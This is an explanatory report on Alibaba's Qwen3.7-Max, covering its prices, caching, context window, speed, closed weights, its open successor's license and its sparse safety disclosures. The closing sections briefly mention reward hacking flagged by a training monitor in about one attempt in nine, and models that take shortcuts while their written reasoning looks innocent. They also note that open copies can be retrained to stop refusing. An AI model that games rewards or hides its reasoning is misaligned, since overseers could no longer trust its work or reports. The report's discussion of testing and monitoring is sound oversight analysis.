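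Models were replaced just as quickly in the autumn. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* put the September version of Qwen3.8-Max ten points below the median of 44 for models in a similar price range. Alibaba had already replaced it with Qwen4-Max. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals* reported Alibaba's claim that the new model outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding. Claude Fable 5.1 already had a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, just as Opus 4.6 did when Alibaba used it for comparison in May. American companies still led Code Arena at the end of November, though Chinese developers had repeatedly matched their models on the Artificial Analysis index within a few months.

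## What did it cost to use, and how fast was it?

Alibaba's international list price for Qwen3.7-Max was $2.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 cost twice as much for input and more than three times as much for output. The actual saving depended on the job, because Qwen3.7-Max generated more text than most models and agent tasks are billed repeatedly for the same input. Qwen3.7-Max was also one of the fastest models at launch, producing about 208 tokens a second.

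### Two prices for cached input

Alibaba gave no price at the May summit and published one a few days later, according to Digital Applied. The output price covers the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

Sources disagree about a third price, for input that Alibaba's service has already processed and stored in a cache. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* gives $0.25 per million tokens, and The Decoder gives $0.50. Both are right, because Alibaba sells two kinds of caching, which Alibaba Cloud's *Context cache* (2026) describes:

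| | Automatic ("implicit") | Marked by the customer ("explicit") |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a million tokens | $2.50, the normal input price | $3.125 (125%) |
| Reusing a million tokens | $0.50 (20%) | $0.25 (10%) |
| Reuse guaranteed? | No | Yes, within five minutes of the last use |

Both kinds of caching work only if a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. Explicit caching saves money the first time a customer reuses the text. Storing the text and reading it once costs 1.35 times the normal input price, compared with 2 times for sending it twice without a cache.

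The list price also depended on where Alibaba ran the model. In Beijing it was 12 yuan for input and 36 for output, or about $1.60 and $4.80 at the exchange rate implied by Alibaba's prices. By September, Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* listed the same low price in Virginia, Frankfurt and Tokyo for customers who let Alibaba process their requests anywhere in the world. Keeping requests out of mainland China raised the input price by about 56%, to $2.50, whether customers chose the Singapore service or a version that runs only in the United States.

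### How the price compared

The table shows list prices from May 2026. The last column gives a common weighted average of the input and output prices, based on three input tokens for every output token. The figures for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 come from China AI Map's *Model matchup*, which gives only this average. Its table is undated, but the index scores match those from May.

| Model | Input | Output | Average, 3:1 |
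|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $11.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $10.00 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | $2.50 | $7.50 | $3.75 |
| Qwen3.6-Max preview | $1.30 | $7.80 | $2.93 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $3.48 | $2.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | – | – | $1.51 |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | – | $1.42 |

Qwen3.7-Max was much cheaper than the American models but cost about two and a half times as much as Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5.1. The price gap with DeepSeek V4 Pro may have been larger than the table shows. China AI Map lists it at $0.544, a quarter of its average at list price, so DeepSeek was probably offering a 75% discount.

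Qwen3.7-Max's input price was almost double that of the Qwen3.6-Max preview, and its output price was slightly lower. But the preview's prices in the table apply only to requests of up to 128,000 input tokens. For longer requests, all tokens were billed at a higher rate, about $2 per million for input and $12 per million for output. Qwen3.7-Max has one price up to a million tokens. A request with 50,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost about 7 cents with the preview and 13 cents with Qwen3.7-Max. With 200,000 input tokens, the costs were about 41 and 51 cents.

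### Arena's $3.13

On 5 June, Arena published a chart of Code Arena scores against prices. It highlighted six models on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other model had both a higher score and a lower price. Qwen3.7-Max was one of them, at $3.13 per million tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 30 points higher and cost $20, while MiniMax-M3 scored nine points lower and cost $1.95.

Arena appears to have combined input and output prices by assuming three output tokens for every input token, which gives (5 + 3 × 25)/4 = $20 for Opus 4.7. The same formula gives $6.25 for Qwen3.7-Max at list price, exactly twice Arena's figure before rounding.

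Around 25 May, the reseller LLM Gateway listed Qwen3.7-Max from Alibaba at 50% off, or $1.25 for input and $3.75 for output, with 27 days left. Qoder's *Qwen3.7-Max at Half Price* (2026) announced a similar discount in Alibaba's Qoder coding tools from 26 May to 22 June. Arena did not explain its figure, but a temporary discount is very likely the reason.

Qwen3.7-Max would have stayed on the price-performance frontier at $6.25. The only model on the frontier that scored higher was Opus 4.7, at $20, so no cheaper model can have beaten Qwen3.7-Max. But the discount made its price look like half of what it would be after June.

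The mix of tokens affects the average price just as much. The list price averages $3.75 with three input tokens for every output token, and $6.25 with three output tokens for every input token. Artificial Analysis uses a mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output, which is the closest of the three to how agents work and averages $1.60.

### Models that write more

Artificial Analysis counted 96.7 million output tokens when it ran its Intelligence Index on Qwen3.7-Max in May. The average was 35 million, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. At list prices, the output alone would have cost:

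| Model | Output tokens | Price per million | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44.5 million | $30.00 | $1,335 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 96.7 million | $7.50 | $725 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 187 million | $3.48 | $651 |

GPT-5.5 cost four times as much per output token as Qwen3.7-Max, but its total output cost was less than twice as high because it generated fewer than half as many tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than half as much per token as Qwen3.7-Max, but its total was only about 10% lower because it generated nearly twice as many.

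Cost per task is a better measure because it accounts for all the tokens a model uses. In August, The Decoder reported about $0.53 per index task for Qwen3.7-Max, $0.57 for GLM-5.2 and $0.86 for Kimi K3. These figures can't be combined with the token counts above because they come from a later version of the index. Qwen3.7-Max had lost some of its appeal by then, since GLM-5.2 scored five points higher for four cents more per task.

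### What a 200-step task costs

For an agent, input usually costs more than output, because the harness resends the whole history at each step. The following example shows how quickly this adds up. It assumes that:

- the first request has 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code
- the model writes 500 tokens at each step, including its reasoning
- each tool result has 1,500 tokens
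- the harness keeps everything, so each request is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before
- the customer pays the international list price

The total input over 200 requests is

200 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 199) = 43.8 million tokens

Of these tokens, 418,000 are new. The rest is earlier text that the harness resends, so the customer pays for each token about 105 times on average. The model's output is 100,000 tokens.

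| Caching | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $109.50 | $0.75 | $110.25 |
| Automatic, with 10% of the old text missed | $31.41 | $0.75 | $32.16 |
| Automatic, with all the old text found | $22.74 | $0.75 | $23.49 |
| Explicit | $12.15 | $0.75 | $12.90 |

Explicit caching cuts the bill by 88%. In that row, the customer pays $1.31 to store the new text and $10.85 to read the old text back. This assumes that the harness marks the end of the history in every request. The coding tool OpenCode, for example, adds these markers automatically when it connects to Alibaba's service, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Explicit Cache Best Practices*.

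The example also assumes that no step takes more than five minutes. If the cache expires during a long test run just before the last step, the input for that step costs $1.31 instead of 11 cents. If every step took more than five minutes, input would cost $136.88 with explicit caching, which is more than it would cost without caching.

A low price per token is a poor guide to an agent's cost unless you also know how many steps the model takes. Without caching, 400 steps would need 167.6 million input tokens, almost four times as many as 200 steps. A model with twice the input price of Qwen3.7-Max that finished the same job in 100 steps would cost $59.50 for input, compared with $109.50 for Qwen3.7-Max in 200 steps.

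Caching doesn't always save customers as much as in this example, where 99% of the input comes from a cache. In November, OpenRouter listed Qwen3.7-Max at $1.475 per million input tokens and $4.425 per million output tokens, 41% below Alibaba's list price. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.55 per million input tokens, apparently because 77.5% of their input came from a cache. Short conversations have less history to reuse, and some requests presumably arrive after the cache has expired.

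### How much fits in the window

The context window of one million tokens was about four times the size of the Qwen3.6-Max preview's. Alibaba Cloud limits the input to 983,616 tokens when reasoning is on, and an input that long leaves 16,384 tokens for the reasoning and answer. If the input, reasoning and answer must all fit in the same window, a customer who wanted room for the longest possible reasoning and answer could send only about 607,000 tokens.

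Early guides gave a lower output limit, about 65,000 tokens, which seems to have been correct at the time. Alibaba Cloud listed the same limit on a page for the 17 May version, so the company probably raised it to 131,072 after launch. Either limit is enough for most agents, which write a little at each step, but the higher one helps when a user wants a whole book chapter or a large program in one answer.

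For agents, Alibaba Cloud recommends the "preserve_thinking" setting, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the input. Without it, the input can show that the model edited a file at step 12 but not why, and the model may retry an idea it has already ruled out. But if 300 of the 500 tokens the model writes at each step in the example are reasoning, keeping them raises the bill with explicit caching from $11.24 to $12.90.

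### How well did it use long inputs?

A model can accept a long text and still miss details in it. Alibaba tested this with MRCR-v2, in which the model must reproduce a particular passage from among several similar ones hidden in a long conversation. Qwen3.7-Max scored 90.4, according to Digital Applied. Alibaba used the version with eight hidden passages, which is harder than finding a single one, but the texts were no longer than 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of the context window. The launch post has no MRCR result for longer texts.

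In its main coding tests, Alibaba limited the model to 256,000 tokens of context on Terminal-Bench and 200,000 on the SWE-bench tests, less than the full window.

AA-LCR is Artificial Analysis's test of reasoning over long documents. Design for Online's *Qwen*, a listing from around June, gives Qwen3.7-Max a score of 69%, while OpenRouter listed 79% in November. The model's score on Humanity's Last Exam also rose between the two listings, so Artificial Analysis most likely changed its grading. The successor, Qwen3.8-Max, scored two points lower on AA-LCR. However, Qwen3.7-Max scored only 14.4% on MLCR-AA, a newer test with long medical texts.

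This evidence suggests that the model could work well with about 100,000 tokens, though not equally well on every subject. Its reliability with 500,000 or more is unclear. For a long job, the harness should ideally summarize old material long before the context window fills up, which also saves money.

### Speed and waiting time

At launch, Artificial Analysis measured Qwen3.7-Max at 208 tokens a second, tied for third place with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only OpenAI's two small open models, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B, were faster, at 238 and 313. By late November, the measured speed had fallen to 151. The cause isn't public, but Alibaba may have had more customers sharing each chip, or moved chips to newer models.

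Users of a reasoning model have to wait for it to start writing and then to finish its reasoning before they see an answer. In May, Qwen3.7-Max produced its first token after about 2.5 seconds. In November, the first token of its answer came after 12.75 seconds, about average for models at a similar price. For a quick question, that wait matters more than the speed of the text that follows.

A fast model also saves less time if it writes a lot. On the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.7-Max wrote 2.8 times as much as the average model, so at 208 tokens a second it took as long as the average model would at 75 tokens a second. This may partly explain why it took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 on Vals AI's Terminal-Bench tasks.

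Customers could get much lower speeds than Artificial Analysis did. OpenRouter measured 60 tokens a second in November. Writing 100,000 tokens for the 200-step task would take about 11 minutes at 151 tokens a second and 28 minutes at 60, not counting tool time and the wait for each reply to start.

Alibaba also limits how much each customer can send. The limit in Singapore is 600 requests and one million tokens a minute, and in Beijing it is five times as high. The last requests in the example have more than 400,000 tokens each, so three agents at that stage could reach the Singapore limit by sending one request a minute each, unless Alibaba doesn't count cached tokens.

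### Cheaper tokens, more expensive tasks

Qwen3.8-Max, which replaced the model in August, cost 20% less per token, at $2.00 for input and $6.00 for output. Alibaba also halved the price of automatically cached input to $0.25. But the average index task cost $1.14, more than twice as much as with Qwen3.7-Max, The Decoder reported. The many extra steps the new model took on office tasks probably explain much of the increase. It was also slower, at 77.6 tokens a second, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

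The extra steps also produced much better work, so the higher cost could easily be worth it for a report that would take a person a day. For simple jobs, Qwen3.7-Max was still the cheaper choice despite its higher prices.

Later versions of the index use far more input. Artificial Analysis lists the September version of Qwen3.8-Max at $10.03 per task. That is about nine times the earlier figure, but the new tasks are longer, so the two aren't directly comparable. The model used 14.6 billion input tokens and 151 million output tokens, a ratio of about 97 to 1. At list prices, the output would cost about $900 and the input $29,200 without caching, or $3,650 if all of it were cached.

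Alibaba cut its prices again in November with Qwen4-Max, which costs 42% less per token than Qwen3.7-Max on Alibaba Cloud in Singapore. The list price of Qwen3.7-Max has not changed.

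## Why were the weights closed, and what could outsiders check?

Alibaba probably kept the weights of Qwen3.7-Max closed to make money, since anyone who wanted to use the model had to buy access from Alibaba or a reseller. The company gave no reason when it announced the model. Less than three months later, it released the weights of a stronger successor under a license that protected much of the same income. Closed weights prevented some outside checks of Qwen3.7-Max, but Alibaba could have answered many of the remaining questions without releasing the weights.

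### Which Qwen models were open?

Alibaba had released closed models before Qwen3.7-Max. By 2024 it was publishing the weights of some Qwen models and withholding those of the most advanced ones. The Max line began in January 2025 with Qwen2.5-Max. Alibaba offered the Max models only through its API and the Qwen Chat app until August 2026, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

Alibaba already had a closed Max model when Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the largest model in the first Qwen3.5 release, came out in February 2026. The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours* names Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as the last open flagship and suggests a more abrupt change, in which Alibaba used to release its Qwen models as open source and then stopped.

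| Generation | First open release | Largest open model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 16 February 2026 | 397 billion |
| Qwen3.6 | 16 April 2026 | 35 billion |
| Qwen3.7 | None | None |
| Qwen3.8 | 12 August 2026 | 2.4 trillion |

The dates come from Qwen's list of open releases, which skips from Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8. In spring 2026, therefore, Alibaba changed how it released the models below Max. The size of the largest open model fell by a factor of 11 between February and April, and the Qwen3.7 generation had no open models.

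### The case for a revenue motive

In May, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors he expected annualized recurring revenue from the company's model and application services to pass RMB 10 billion (about $1.4 billion) in the June quarter and RMB 30 billion by the end of the year. This measure is what the services would earn in a year if current subscriptions and usage held steady. Wu also described this income as "high-margin", according to Alibaba Cloud.

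Closed weights help protect such margins. If a model is open and its license allows it, any cloud company can run it and sell access without paying the developer, and competition then pushes the price towards the cost of computing. With Qwen3.7-Max, even resellers had to get the model from Alibaba.

Wu's prepared remarks didn't mention closed weights. Commentators inferred the link. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, for example, noted that at about the same time, Alibaba had started charging for access to Qwen Code and the Qwen team's leadership had changed. It concluded that Alibaba wanted to earn money from its best models rather than reach as many people as possible.

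The Qwen Code change fits that explanation. Qwen still describes the program as open source, so the charge was presumably for using the models behind it. Coding agents use so many tokens that free access is expensive to provide.

The change of leadership is weaker evidence. Junyang Lin, the team's technical lead, left in March 2026. Some observers feared that Alibaba would move away from open models, but the company said it would continue with them, and it published two Qwen3.6 models the month after he left. Lin had also led the development of both the closed Qwen3-Max and the open Qwen3.5, so the Max line was closed long before he left. The new leaders may have been less willing to release large models, but there is no direct evidence of this.

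### Did the money arrive?

Wu said on the next earnings call that the recurring revenue had passed RMB 16 billion by August, according to StatementDog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Alibaba almost certainly met its June forecast for this revenue, because otherwise it would have had to grow by more than 60% in about seven weeks. According to StatementDog's summary of the call, management kept its target of RMB 30 billion by the end of December, which required growth of roughly 15% a month.

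Alibaba's later results make the target look plausible but not certain. Revenue from all AI-related products rose from RMB 12.4 billion in the June quarter to RMB 17.9 billion in the September quarter (程, 2026, *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*), an increase of about 44%. If model and application services grew at the same pace from August, they would reach about RMB 27 billion by the end of the year. However, the 44% figure also covers rented computing power, which may grow at a different rate.

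None of this shows how much closed weights contributed. Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026) points out that the November results don't break down revenue by model. According to StatementDog's summary of the August call, management said that Alibaba's own models still brought in most of the revenue, but that the other companies' models it sells access to earned a substantial amount at similar margins. One of those was Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released with open weights and Alibaba ran for customers on its M890 servers, so Alibaba can evidently make money from a model without controlling its weights.

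Alibaba had reason to want more income from its models. In the September quarter, the division that contains its AI labs and the Qwen app lost RMB 10.5 billion on revenue of RMB 4.4 billion, by the company's adjusted measure of operating profit. It had lost RMB 3.4 billion a year earlier. Exame reported that Alibaba blamed higher AI investment and the cost of running the app.

### The August reversal

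In July, days after Moonshot made Kimi K3 available, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at a conference in Shanghai and promised to release the weights. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* described the move as probably intended in part to counter Kimi K3's momentum. Moonshot had also promised open weights, but people could then use Kimi K3 only through Moonshot's own app and API.

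Alibaba released the weights on 12 August as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the first open model of the Max class. The model uses only 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters for each token, but all 2.4 trillion have to be in memory. At eight bits each, they take up 2.4 terabytes, which would require at least 17 of Alibaba's 144-gigabyte M890 chips. Most people who wanted to run a Qwen3.8 model themselves were better off with the 27-billion-parameter version, which Alibaba published two days later.

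The downloadable Max model is also more limited than the hosted version Alibaba sells. It handles only text and always reasons before answering, according to Qwen's model card. The hosted version accepts images, can answer without reasoning and has a default context window of a million tokens. The downloadable model's default is about 262,000 tokens, but users can extend it to a million. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* incorrectly says that it doesn't support the full window.

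### A license with a revenue limit

The 27-billion-parameter model has an Apache 2.0 license, which lets people use, change and redistribute it commercially. Alibaba wrote its own license for the Max model. Companies that sell access to AI models or offer an "AI work assistant" need a separate agreement with Alibaba once their revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). Internal use is exempt, so a hospital group with billions in revenue could run the model for its own staff without asking Alibaba. Some single-purpose tools are also exempt.

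eWeek describes a limit on the revenue of the whole business, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes one on the revenue of the service built on the model. A big cloud company would need an agreement before signing up its first customer under the first version, but could build the service into a sizable business before needing one under the second.

Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) argues that the license protects Alibaba's own platform. The restrictions support this, because they apply to the same kinds of product as Alibaba's Model Studio, which sells access to models, and QwenWork, an AI work assistant.

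The August release therefore narrows the revenue explanation without refuting it. Alibaba apparently cared more about keeping large competitors from selling its best model than about keeping the weights secret. Closed weights prevented such sales completely in May, and the August license largely prevented them while letting researchers and smaller companies use the model.

Competition probably explains the timing of Alibaba's decision to open a Max model. When Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max, it had the highest Intelligence Index score of any Chinese model, so customers who wanted the best Chinese model had to pay Alibaba. Kimi K3, released in July with a promise of open weights, scored 13 points higher on the version of the index used in August. Charging for exclusive access to a model is hard when a better one will soon be available for download. *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source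 for First Time* (Lv, 2026) also links the decision to the success of other Chinese companies with cheap, open models.

Wu gave investors a different business reason for open models, saying that they increase demand for Alibaba's cloud services. Alibaba (2026) made the same case in its August results, citing more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models. This may well be true, since a company that builds on a Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's servers to run it. But the same argument applied in May, when Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, so it can't explain the change by itself.

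### What outsiders couldn't do

Anyone with access to the API could test Qwen3.7-Max's answers, speed and cost, as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI did. But no one outside Alibaba could keep a fixed copy. Customers can request a dated version, such as the one from 20 May, but they have to trust that Alibaba runs it unchanged and keeps it available. Hosted models can change quickly. Alibaba released a further-trained version of Qwen3.8-Max on 2 September, a month after the original, according to TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026). The original weights people had downloaded in August stayed the same, so researchers can repeat a test on them years later.

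In May, Alibaba's scores for Qwen3.7-Max on CoWorkBench ranged from 66.0 to 68.3, depending on the harness. In August, Qwen listed it at 64.6. Alibaba may have changed the tasks, the settings or the version of the model, or the drop may be chance. To find out, outsiders would need both the tasks and a fixed copy of the model.

A discrepancy between two Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores is easier to investigate. Qwen reported a score of 74.5 for Qwen3.7-Max, using Claude Code and a five-hour limit, while Vals AI had measured 61.1 with another harness and the usual time limits. The test is public, so anyone willing to pay for the tokens can vary the harness and the limits to see which affects the score more, even without access to the weights.

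Closed weights prevent outsiders from studying the model's internals. With the weights, researchers can record the numbers a model computes while it works and look for patterns, such as a signal that might appear when the model knowingly takes a shortcut, even if its written reasoning looks innocent. They can also retrain the model slightly to see whether it has a dangerous skill that it normally refuses to use. Outsiders didn't even know how many parameters Qwen3.7-Max had. By contrast, the Qwen3.8-Max model card lists 92 layers, each with 512 "experts" (parts of the network that specialize during training), of which 11 process any given token.

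Open weights let developers reproduce a model, as 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) says, but only in the sense of running or modifying a copy. Training the same model from scratch would also require the data and methods, which Alibaba has not disclosed for Qwen3.7-Max or Qwen3.8-Max. Even with the weights of Qwen3.7-Max, outsiders couldn't have confirmed that its training environments excluded the benchmarks.

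Alibaba could also have released much more about Qwen3.7-Max while keeping the weights closed, including the finished kernel from the 35-hour run and the promised technical report.

### What Alibaba published about safety

In its 20 May announcement, Alibaba mentioned safety once, saying that its cloud platform, Model Studio, had "built-in safety governance guardrails" to keep agents within defined boundaries. This claim is about the platform, not the behavior of Qwen3.7-Max. The announcement didn't specify the boundaries or include any test of the guardrails.

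Such guardrails can do more when the agent runs on Alibaba's platform, which could block a command that deletes a customer's database. If a programmer instead connects Qwen3.7-Max to Claude Code, the commands run on the programmer's own computer, and Alibaba handles only the text going to and from the model. Alibaba could still withhold a dangerous tool call, but it would know less about what the command would do on that computer.

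A useful safety assessment of an agent would also test the model itself, for example how much it helps with cyberattacks, whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and what it does when a task seems to require access it doesn't have. These tests are especially important for a model that Alibaba advertised as able to work for 35 hours without supervision. The reward-hacking monitor flagged about one training attempt in nine, but customers can't infer from that how often the finished model cheats.

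American developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI usually publish the results of such tests in a "system card" when they release a flagship model. Their written frameworks also set out which safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous abilities. These documents are the companies' own accounts and also need outside checking, but they contain specific results that others can dispute. Alibaba's May announcement included no comparable results or framework.

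The model card for the Qwen3.8-Max weights also lists no tests for misuse or for resistance to malicious instructions. The closest of its 31 benchmarks is HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions. The others include tests of coding, office work, law and finance.

The gap matters more for an open model. While Qwen3.7-Max was available only through Alibaba's service, the company could block harmful requests, cut off customers who misused the model, or withdraw it. People who run their own copy of Qwen3.8-Max can leave out Alibaba's guardrails and retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and Alibaba can't take the weights back.
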